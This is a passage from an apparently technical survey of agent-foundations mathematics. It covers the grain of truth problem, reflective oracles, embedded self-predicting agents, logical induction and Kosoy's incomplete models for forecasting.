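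The main idea of the proof is that bad forecasts can't continue forever. The bounded-loss guarantee limits how much worse a player with a grain of truth can forecast than someone who knew the others' true strategies. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins goes further, showing that the player's forecasts of the entire future become accurate. A best response to nearly correct forecasts is nearly a best response to the truth. But the forecasts become accurate only for what actually happens, so a player can stay wrong about how the others would have reacted to moves it never made.

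Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players either cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, but both players are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever", where t can be infinite. A player who is nearly sure that the opponent will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and once anyone has defected, the best response is to keep defecting. The best response is therefore always in the class, whatever the player's prior. Both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

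In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out that this breaks down if we add tit for tat to the class. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player defects in round 9 while the opponent is still cooperating. The opponent will then defect in round 10 under every strategy in the class. But if the opponent might be playing tit for tat, it could be worth cooperating in round 10 to see whether cooperation resumes. No strategy in the class defects first and then cooperates again, so in that case the best response is outside the class.

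### Why such priors are hard to find

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case because defecting is the better move in each round, whatever the opponent does. Matching pennies is harder. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if their choices match, and Bob wins if they differ.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian who plays best responses and whose strategy s is deterministic. Given the moves so far, s determines Bob's next move, so Alice could use the strategy "play whatever s plays next". Bob loses every round against this strategy. If his prior gave it any weight, he would eventually forecast Alice's moves correctly. He would then see that s would lose every round from then on, and that he could win the current round by doing the opposite. He would therefore stop following s, which contradicts the assumption that s is his strategy. So his prior gives no weight to Alice's strategy, even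 though it makes the same moves as his own.

The economist John Nachbar proved general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states them as four properties that a class of strategies can't have all at once. Three of the properties are that the players learn to predict each other, that the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions, and that each player has a nearly best response within the class. The fourth, purity, is that for every randomized strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that picks only actions to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability. The result covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and moving after the opponent is better than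 moving first.

### The diagonal argument

The same difficulty arises without any game. Suppose a learner predicts a sequence of bits with a Bayesian mixture M. At each step, an environment D outputs the bit that is less likely under M given the bits so far, or 0 if both are equally likely. M therefore assigns every bit that appears a probability of at most ½, so the learner's log loss is at least 1 bit per step.

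Now suppose that D were in the learner's class with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰. D is deterministic, so as a hypothesis it gives probability 1 to each bit it outputs and has no loss at all. By the bounded-loss guarantee, the learner's total loss could then never exceed 0 + 20 = 20 bits. But after 21 steps the loss is at least 21 bits. With any other positive weight w, the contradiction comes as soon as the number of steps n exceeds log₂(1/w), because

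$$n \;\le\; -\log_2 M(x_1 \dots x_n) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

would have to hold for every n. So D is not in the class.

This proof works for every class, however large. Running D only requires calculating M and comparing the result with ½, so D is computable if M is. So no computable Bayesian learner can have every computable environment in its class. AIXI's mixture is uncomputable, which protects AIXI from computable environments like D, but not from a world that contains something as powerful as AIXI.

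Adding the missing hypothesis to the class doesn't help, because it changes M, and the new mixture has its own D. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* how the problem recurs with two players. If we add Alice's best response to the strategies Bob considers, Bob's best response may change. Adding his new strategy to those Alice considers may then change hers, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses of players who reason with it.

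### Reflective oracles

If Alice's program runs Bob's to see what he will do, and Bob's also runs hers, neither ever finishes, so this doesn't avoid the circle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer by itself. The best-known kind tells a program whether any ordinary program will eventually halt. This isn't enough for Alice, because a machine with such an oracle can predict ordinary machines but can't in general predict another machine with the same oracle.

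Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to that same oracle. A query consists of a machine T, which may flip coins and query the oracle itself, and a fraction p. It asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle O has to satisfy

$$\Pr(T=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p)=1, \qquad \Pr(T=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p)=0.$$

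If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can give either answer and can choose at random, with any odds.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. A machine can query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than ½, the rule would require q = 1, which makes 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were less than ½, the rule would require q = 0, which makes 1 − q equal to 1. The only consistent value is q = ½, so every reflective oracle has to answer this query with a fair coin flip.

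An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

where u(1) and u(0) are the expected utilities of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is greater than ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about this machine with p = ½ and takes whichever action the oracle names. It never has to run its opponent's program.

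In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that Alice and Bob play heads. Alice wins with probability b if she plays heads and 1 − b if she plays tails. The formula therefore gives b, and she is in effect asking whether Bob plays heads more than half the time. Bob wants to differ, so for him the formula gives 1 − a. If b were greater than ½, Alice would always play heads, so Bob would always play tails and b would be 0. If b were less than ½, Alice would always play tails, so Bob would always play heads and b would be 1. So b must be ½, and by the same reasoning a must be ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, not from an instruction in either program.

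Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist. They also proved that in any game with finitely many players and actions, agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes them play it. The environment is a program that contains other agents, so the agents don't need a separate list of players. But each agent already knows its world's program, or at least has a fixed belief about it, so these results involve no learning.

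### A class that contains its own Bayesians

Leike and colleagues added learning. They fixed a reflective oracle and took as their class every environment that a probabilistic machine with this oracle can generate. Some machines run forever without producing an output, and the oracle assigns the leftover probability to one output or another. It does so consistently, so its answers about a given machine are always based on the same probabilities.

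They then showed that the Bayesian mixture over the class is itself in the class. Roughly, a machine can draw another machine at random from the prior, use it to generate a history, and repeat both steps until the history matches what the agent has observed. It then outputs the drawn machine's next symbol. This is an ordinary randomized procedure, and it predicts exactly as the mixture does.

They also showed that for every environment in the class, some machine with the oracle acts optimally in it. A machine can approximate the value of each action to any precision, but if two actions are equally good, no approximation will determine which to choose. A query to the oracle always returns an answer. Together these results solve the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian agent whose prior covers this class is itself a machine with the oracle, so environments containing several such agents are also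 in the class, and each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

A machine in the class can approximate the environment D from the diagonal argument. It queries the oracle on whether M gives the next bit a probability greater than ½ of being 1, then outputs the opposite. Suppose that this machine has prior weight 2⁻²⁰. Whenever M's probability isn't exactly ½, the oracle's answer is certain, and M loses at least 1 bit while the correct hypothesis loses nothing. The bounded-loss guarantee implies that this happens at most 20 times on average. At all other steps, M's probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random. The original D, which always outputs 0 when there is a tie, is still outside the class, so the solution depends on assuming that everything in the world gets its answers about M from the oracle.

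The class avoids Nachbar's result because the class lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues describe a randomized strategy that goes through a list of all machines and, in round t, asks the oracle about machine t and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list. If one is number 57, it takes an action in round 57 that the randomized strategy never takes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another impossibility result in 2001. A rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. If we add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range, exact ties have probability zero, and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the exact values enough to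 make them equal. The reply seems correct, but it means that convergence depends on the oracle producing exact ties.

### What the players learn

A grain of truth isn't always enough for good play. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that they have an opponent. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always plays heads, so Alice wins two thirds of the rounds and Bob one third. Alice could win every round by always playing heads, and Bob could win every round by playing the opposite of her pattern. But each player's prior gives very high probability to never getting another reward after departing from the current routine. Neither tries anything else, so neither learns that this is false. Both priors give the true environment positive weight, and both players correctly predict what happens, but their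 play doesn't approach an equilibrium.

This is the problem of traps again. Leike and colleagues deal with it through Thompson sampling, in which the agent explores because it acts on randomly drawn hypotheses. They proved that if all the agents do this in any computable game, even one they don't know, then for any ε > 0 the probability that a given agent's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The agents still may not learn how the others would respond in situations that never arise. The 2016 paper only summarizes the multi-agent results, and the proofs are in Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

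For Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, with a known repeated game and no forced exploration, the 2016 paper said that convergence followed immediately from their theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that it had not properly proved this, and that it had wrongly required each player to know that the others were Bayesian. They supplied the missing construction, a strategy ζ in the class that gives every possible sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy π in the class gives it:

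$$\zeta(\cdot) \;\ge\; c_\pi\, \pi(\cdot), \qquad c_\pi > 0.$$

A player that forecasts its opponents with ζ has a grain of truth about every strategy in the class. The best response to ζ is also in the class, so if all players forecast and respond this way, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to them. This result came more than thirty years after the theorem.

These are results about the limit, and they don't say how many rounds the players will need.

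### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its observations and plans its actions, but it never predicts those actions. That makes sense for an agent outside the world, but if the agent is inside the world, its hypotheses could also describe the agent itself, and they might include the possibility that it won't act as planned.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it takes its control over its future actions for granted. Wyeth's alternative uses a single distribution ξ over whole sequences of actions and observations. At time t, after history h, it chooses

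$$a_t \in \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h, a\Big],$$

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ_i its discount weight. The agent picks only its next action and uses ξ to predict the rest, including its own later actions. If it has seen itself misbehave in hot rooms, it will expect to misbehave there again.

This agent is not guaranteed to learn to predict itself with AIXI's usual class, because the process that produces its actions is too complex to be in that class. If the class is built with a reflective oracle, it includes the agent's policy, so the agent's forecasts of its own behaviour become accurate along the path it actually follows.

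The drawback is that the agent can now doubt its own future choices. In Wyeth's example, an agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water. Suppose that staying put is worth 0.6, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will choose to swim, jumping in is worth 0.5, so it stays where it is. It would have swum, but it never jumps, so it never learns this. AIXI would plan both moves together and swim across. Wyeth stated a theorem that an agent with nearly complete trust in itself acts nearly optimally in deterministic environments, but later added a note that the proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

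The question of whether an agent should trust its later self, which MIRI had studied with proofs, therefore also arises for an agent that doesn't prove anything and whose hypothesis class contains the truth.

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues, mostly Google researchers but also Hutter, published a much longer treatment of self-prediction. Their agents' hypotheses are "universes", each describing both the agent and its environment, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If an agent assigns probability p to its copy making the same choice, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better if p is greater than 5/7.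 An ordinary Bayesian agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own will always defect.

The correlation can come from the prior itself, without an extra assumption. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours universes in which the agent's actions carry information about the actions of others. Meulemans and colleagues prove a version of this.

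Meulemans and colleagues show that, given a grain of truth, the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with everyone else's. This is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium, because wrong beliefs about actions that an agent never takes could sustain such an equilibrium. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true correlations. To supply the grain of truth, they construct a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use that same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

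### One oracle for everyone

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, had already objected to this approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). There are many reflective oracles, and the solution to the grain of truth problem works only if all the agents use the same one. In Kosoy's view, this amounts to assuming that someone centrally coordinated the agents' designs to make them compatible.

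Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards each other on a narrow road and will pass safely if both steer left or both steer right. Both outcomes are equilibria, so there is a reflective oracle that makes both drivers steer left and another that makes both steer right. If Alice has the first and Bob has the second, they crash. If they could repeat the game, this particular mismatch needn't last, because "always steer right" is a computable strategy and Alice's class contains it.

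However, learning can't fix every mismatch. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, because an oracle may assign any probabilities to the outputs of machines that never halt, so its answers about those machines can encode any sequence. Alice can run only countably many machines with her oracle, too few to cover the uncountably many sequences. Whichever oracle she has, Bob could have another that lets him play strategies missing from her class, which would make her problem non-realizable again.

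Wyeth and colleagues accept much of this. They find it hard to justify a shared oracle as an assumption about people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The Reflective Universal Inductor doesn't obviously escape the objection either, since the consistency it provides is for agents that use the same inductor.

Kosoy's objection seems strong for agents that are strangers to each other. It is weaker for an agent and its successor, because the agent designs the successor and could give it the same oracle. But the agent could then use the oracle to calculate the probability of each of the successor's actions to any precision, so the problem of Vingean reflection wouldn't arise, just as it doesn't for a logically omniscient agent.

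The agents can do this only because they have unlimited computing power, which Demski and Garrabrant count among the major limitations of the approach. But Leike and colleagues showed that one reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge to its answers. For each k, the program looks for a table of answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It tests the table by running the machines in those queries for k steps, and goes back to try another if the answers break the oracle's rule. Each answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell from the guesses so far whether it has. An agent that had to act by a deadline would be using answers of unknown quality, and the convergence theorems don't cover such an agent.

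Wyeth accepts that every agent inside a computationally bounded universe must also be bounded, and that a theory of unbounded embedded agents could therefore be a "theory of nothing".

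## 2016–2017: logical induction and incomplete models

An agent with limited computing power is often unsure about facts that already follow from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because they haven't seen the input, which might depend on a coin toss. They may also be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they haven't worked that out. This second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and unlike the first, it can be resolved by thinking alone.

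Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Because of this logical omniscience, a perfect reasoner never faces the problem of Vingean reflection. Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, wanted a standard that a limited reasoner could meet, and they based it on betting rather than proof.

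### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction can be described as a market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets the prices and has to buy and sell at them. Its price for φ is its probability for φ. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

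Each day, a trader uses a strategy that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. The trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above.

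For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 30, the trader is never more than $15 down on any valuation, and after that it gains 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

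Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes a standard from an older argument for the laws of probability, that a rational person's bets should never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet that standard, because a bookmaker who knows a logical fact the reasoner doesn't can win money from the reasoner.

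It isn't obvious that any prices meet the new criterion. The hard case is a sentence about its own price, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". At 40 cents the sentence is true, so everyone should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in much the same way, by leaving the answer unspecified at the exact threshold.

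With this restriction, Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines the efficient traders into one big trader, adding more of them each day and capping what each can lose. It then uses an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the big trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the big trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the big trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, for a total of at most $1.

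### What the prices learn

MIRI's work on successors had lacked a model of an agent that knows general facts about a program without knowing its outputs. A logical inductor is such an agent. Suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that no single proof covers every input. For each input n, let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program on n eventually proves φₙ.

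A trader could wait for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 95 cents, buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 5 cents and start again. If there were infinitely many such days, this trader would exploit the market. So from some day on, φₙ costs at least 95 cents on day n, and the same argument works for any threshold below $1. The inductor becomes confident about input n by day n, even if the program would need a billion years to finish on that input. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, gives the general argument: if prices didn't reflect a pattern that an efficient method can identify, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market.

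Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient method can find. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) for any but the smallest n. Let sentence n be "this digit is a 7". The sentence is easy to write down, but arithmetic proves or refutes it far too late to help. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of such sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true in the long run, and if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different fraction. They prove that the price of sentence n on day n then converges to p. If these digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the inductor will come to give each a 10% chance of being a 7. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could profit by continuing to buy shares, because one in ten would pay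 out $1.

An inductor can therefore have its successor's complete source code and still hold sensible probabilities about what the successor will do.

These results are about the long run. If all of an inductor's prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros, it would still meet the criterion, because one bad day can't give a trader unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and that the algorithm wastes computing power. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

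### Trusting a later self

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that human mathematicians can usually trust their future reasoning fairly well. Their self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor has a similar kind of trust in its own future beliefs.

Let f(n) be some day after day n, such as 2n, and let φₙ be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down. Write Pₙ for the prices on day n and Eₙ for the expected values that follow from them. Let wₙ be a weight that depends on the later price of φₙ, the price on day f(n). The weight is 0 if that price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ for some small δ, and rises in a straight line in between. The theorem is

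$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}_{\varphi_n}\cdot w_n\big] \;\gtrsim\; p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[w_n\big],$$

where the indicator of φₙ is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and the symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ[wₙ] gives roughly "if I will later think that φ is more than p likely, then φ is at least p likely". The division is safe only if Eₙ[wₙ] doesn't itself shrink to zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee about later opinions that the inductor considers less and less likely to occur.

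The reason is again that a trader could profit from any other prices. A trader can buy a share today that pays wₙ dollars if φₙ is true, wait until day f(n), when wₙ is known, and then sell wₙ ordinary shares of φₙ at the later price. The two holdings cancel whether or not φₙ is true, so the trader keeps wₙ times the later price, minus what it paid today. Today's price for the first share must therefore match today's expectation of wₙ times the later price. Whenever wₙ is positive, the later price is above p, so this expectation is at least p·Eₙ[wₙ].

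In the dam example, suppose the controller B is agent A's later self and A models the river with a program, so whether a plan works is a logical fact. Let φₙ be "the plan that B chooses on day f(n) keeps the town dry". A can write this sentence without knowing which plan B will choose. If A is nearly certain that B will be more than 99% sure of its plan, then for large n, A will already be about 99% sure that the plan works, so A has a general reason to trust a choice it can't predict.

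Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because it limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, while the inductor's trust is a relation between its prices. The inductor doesn't have to prove that its later beliefs are right, or even that it is an inductor. Its prices are still consistent with Löb's theorem. If a theory T can't prove φ, then by Löb's theorem it can't prove "if T proves φ, then φ" either. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of any sentence that T can't prove converges to less than $1. So the inductor may become confident of the link that A was missing in the Löbian obstacle, but it never becomes certain. Similarly, it learns to expect that no proof in T of up to 2ⁿ symbols, or any other computable limit on length, will contain a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that T is consistent.

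Settling for probabilities does not by itself avoid the paradox, because a sentence can refer to the later price. Let φₙ be "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so an inductor that trusted every later opinion of at least 50% would be badly wrong. The gradual weight wₙ deals with this. The later price of φₙ settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. If p is 50%, the weight is then almost zero and the theorem requires almost nothing. If p is 49% and δ is small, the weight is 1, and the inductor correctly gives φₙ a probability of about 50%. The inductor avoids the paradox by trusting its later self's opinions only to a limited precision.

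This improves on trust based on proofs but covers only part of the original problem. The later self is the same inductor after more thinking, not a new machine with its own way of setting prices. The theorem also compares today with a definite later day, so it doesn't cover the endless postponement in the procrastination paradox. An agent deciding whether to run a particular successor also doesn't know whether n is large enough yet.

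### A regularity that a mixture can miss

A trader can profit from one pattern without predicting anything else, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every possible sequence of observations. That requirement is a handicap in a world that is too complex to model fully but has some simple features.

Suppose that a learner observes a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. Each odd-numbered bit repeats the previous odd-numbered bit 90% of the time. The learner has two hypotheses:

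- Hypothesis 1 is certain that the even bits are 0 and treats the odd bits as flips of a fair coin. It loses nothing on the even bits and 1 bit on each odd bit, so it loses 1 bit per pair.
- Hypothesis 2 gives each even bit an 80% chance of being 0, and gives a 90% chance to its guess that an odd bit will repeat the previous one. It loses about 0.32 bits on each even bit and an average of 0.47 on each odd bit, so it loses about 0.79 bits per pair.

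Hypothesis 2 gains about 0.21 bits on hypothesis 1 with every pair. After 100 pairs it is about 21 bits ahead, so the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of about two million, and the learner's forecasts are practically those of hypothesis 2. The learner gives the next even bit an 80% chance of being 0, although all 100 even bits so far were 0 and hypothesis 1 predicted every one of them with certainty. After a million pairs the forecast will still be 80%. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses as wholes, so the learner can't use one hypothesis for the even bits and the other for the odd bits.

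A gambler who buys a share in "the next even bit is 0" for 80 cents makes 20 cents on every pair of bits without risk. A market that met a criterion like the one for logical inductors couldn't keep underpricing the share this way.

### Hypotheses that leave something out

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, adapted the market from logical sentences to sequences of observations. Each hypothesis is an incomplete model, which is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, "every even bit is 0" becomes the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits may be coin flips under one of these distributions and repeat under another, and the hypothesis assigns no probabilities to these alternatives. Kosoy describes this as a hybrid of probability and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be given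 probabilities. Kosoy's own example is a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it.

The sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The even-bits set is convex because if the even bits are certain to be 0 under two distributions, they are certain to be 0 under any mixture of them. It is also closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its members. A closed convex set of distributions is a credal set. (Kosoy's definition requires only convexity, and closedness comes in through a technical condition in the theorem.)

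An incomplete model can also constrain probabilities without fixing them. In another of Kosoy's examples, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value has a probability of at least 0.1. This model fits any process, however complex, that the learner sees through a sensor whose reading is uniformly random 30% of the time. Similarly, a model in which heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 on every flip, whatever came before, is true of a fair coin, although a model that fixes the probability at 0.4 or 0.6 is not.

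Kosoy calls the setting "partially realizable". The agent's hypothesis class only needs to contain a constraint that the true distribution satisfies, not the distribution itself, and the constraint can be far simpler than the world.

Kosoy's forecaster works like the market for logical inductors. A countable set of gamblers bets against it, and it chooses forecasts at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit. Each gambler has a limited budget, so none can win an unlimited amount from the others. For example, if a gambler buys one share in "the next even bit is 0" each time, and the forecaster gives this a probability of q, the gambler makes a profit of 1 − q. The total profit must stay finite, so q must converge to 1.

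The general case needs convexity. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet is fair according to the forecast but has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. With the noisy sensor, a forecaster that gave the value 0 a probability of 0.02 would be selling shares worth at least 10 cents for 2 cents. If the set isn't convex, there may be no such bet. For example, if the chance of heads on the next flip is either 0.4 or 0.6 and the forecast is 0.5, a bet on heads has a positive expected profit if the chance is 0.6 but a negative one if it is 0.4.

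### The convergence theorem

Let H be a countable collection of incomplete models. For each model M in H, let Mₙ(x) be the set of distributions that M still allows after the first n observations of the sequence x. Kosoy proves that there is a forecaster F such that, whenever the true distribution μ belongs to some M in H,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F_n(x),\,M_n(x)\big)=0$$

with μ-probability 1. Here Fₙ(x) is the forecast after n observations, and dₙ measures its distance from the nearest distribution in Mₙ(x). If μ satisfies several of the models, the forecasts converge to all of them.

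The theorem assumes little about the environment. An adversary could choose μ and even make it depend on the forecasts. The observations must come from compact spaces, which include all finite sets. The sets Mₙ(x) must be convex, must depend on the observations in a suitably closed way, and must contain the true conditional distribution for almost every history that μ can produce. Letting Mₙ(x) contain every distribution consistent with the past would meet these conditions but make the guarantee empty. When the observations come from finite sets, there is a smallest valid choice, which gives the strongest guarantee.

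The distance dₙ must also be chosen in advance, and it determines how far ahead the forecasts become reliable. In Kosoy's example, a difference between two sequences counts half as much with each further step into the future. The learner then becomes nearly certain that the rule will hold for the next even bit, or for the one fifty pairs ahead, but not that it will hold forever. A Bayesian with the truth in its class, however, comes to forecast the entire future accurately.

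The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Kosoy does not analyze how much computation a forecaster needs, beyond noting that it always needs more than any of the hypotheses it learns from. The theorem constrains forecasts of the odd bits only if some other model in H covers them. Otherwise, a forecaster can assign them any probability, but an agent must still decide how to act when its hypothesis leaves something unspecified, a problem Kosoy took up later.

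### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can handle the even-bits example by adding a third hypothesis that is certain about the even bits and uses the 90% guesses for the odd bits. This hypothesis loses only about 0.47 bits per pair. Even if its prior weight is a million times smaller than that of hypothesis 2, its posterior weight catches up after about 62 pairs, and the learner then becomes nearly certain that the even bits are zero.

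The reply is a good one, but the learner needs a combined hypothesis for each pairing of a partial rule with a way of filling in the rest. With 100 rules and 100 ways of filling in, that makes 10,000 hypotheses. If there are 20 rules about separate features of the world and any subset of them might hold, there are about a million subsets, each of which still needs filling in. The extra hypotheses greatly increase the computation required but have only a small effect on prediction, because spreading the prior equally over 10,000 hypotheses adds at most about 13 bits to the total loss.

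A further problem arises if nothing in the class predicts the odd bits well. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, already includes every computable combination of a rule with a way of filling in the rest. Yet Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), show that it can fail to learn that each even bit copies the odd bit before it. As Kusum recounts in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), they use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, its probability for the correct bit stays below some fixed number less than 1. The failure depends on a technical defect in the mixture, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of its programs stop producing output. A version that rescales them to add up to 1 learns every computable rule of this kind, though it isn't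 computable either.

The most useful hypothesis to add would be "follow the rule where it applies, and use the learner's own forecast everywhere else". Its loss equals the learner's on the odd bits and is zero on the even bits. If its prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bounded-loss guarantee therefore limits the learner's total loss on the even bits to 100 bits, whatever the odd bits are. Each forecast that gives the correct value of an even bit a probability of 80% or less adds at least 0.32 bits of loss, so the learner can make at most 310 such forecasts.

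This hypothesis refers to the mixture that contains it, the same circularity that Kalai and Lehrer's players faced. The circularity causes no problem for a fixed list of rules that give exact probabilities for some of the bits, because where a rule doesn't apply, the learner can average the other hypotheses and let the rule copy the result. Kosoy notes that learning theorists had already studied such rules as "sleeping experts". Including every computable rule together with the learner's own forecasts is harder, because the diagonal argument prevents a computable learner from having every computable hypothesis in its class.

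Kusum does this with a reflective oracle. The resulting class contains every hypothesis that an ordinary program can produce by editing the learner's own forecasts. Let l and u be computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1, which may depend on the history. Let dₜ be the distance from the learner's forecast at step t to the interval between them. Kusum proves that for every distribution μ that respects the bounds,

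$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t} d_t^2\Big]\;\le\;\big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2,$$

where K(l, u) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant. If K(l, u) + C is 100, the forecasts fall outside the interval by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, over an infinite future.

Kosoy's theorem has no such rate, but it covers many more kinds of constraint. Kusum's covers intervals for the next bit and can be extended to events in any fixed number of future bits. It also needs an oracle that no real computer has, so a limited agent can't use it to avoid incomplete models.

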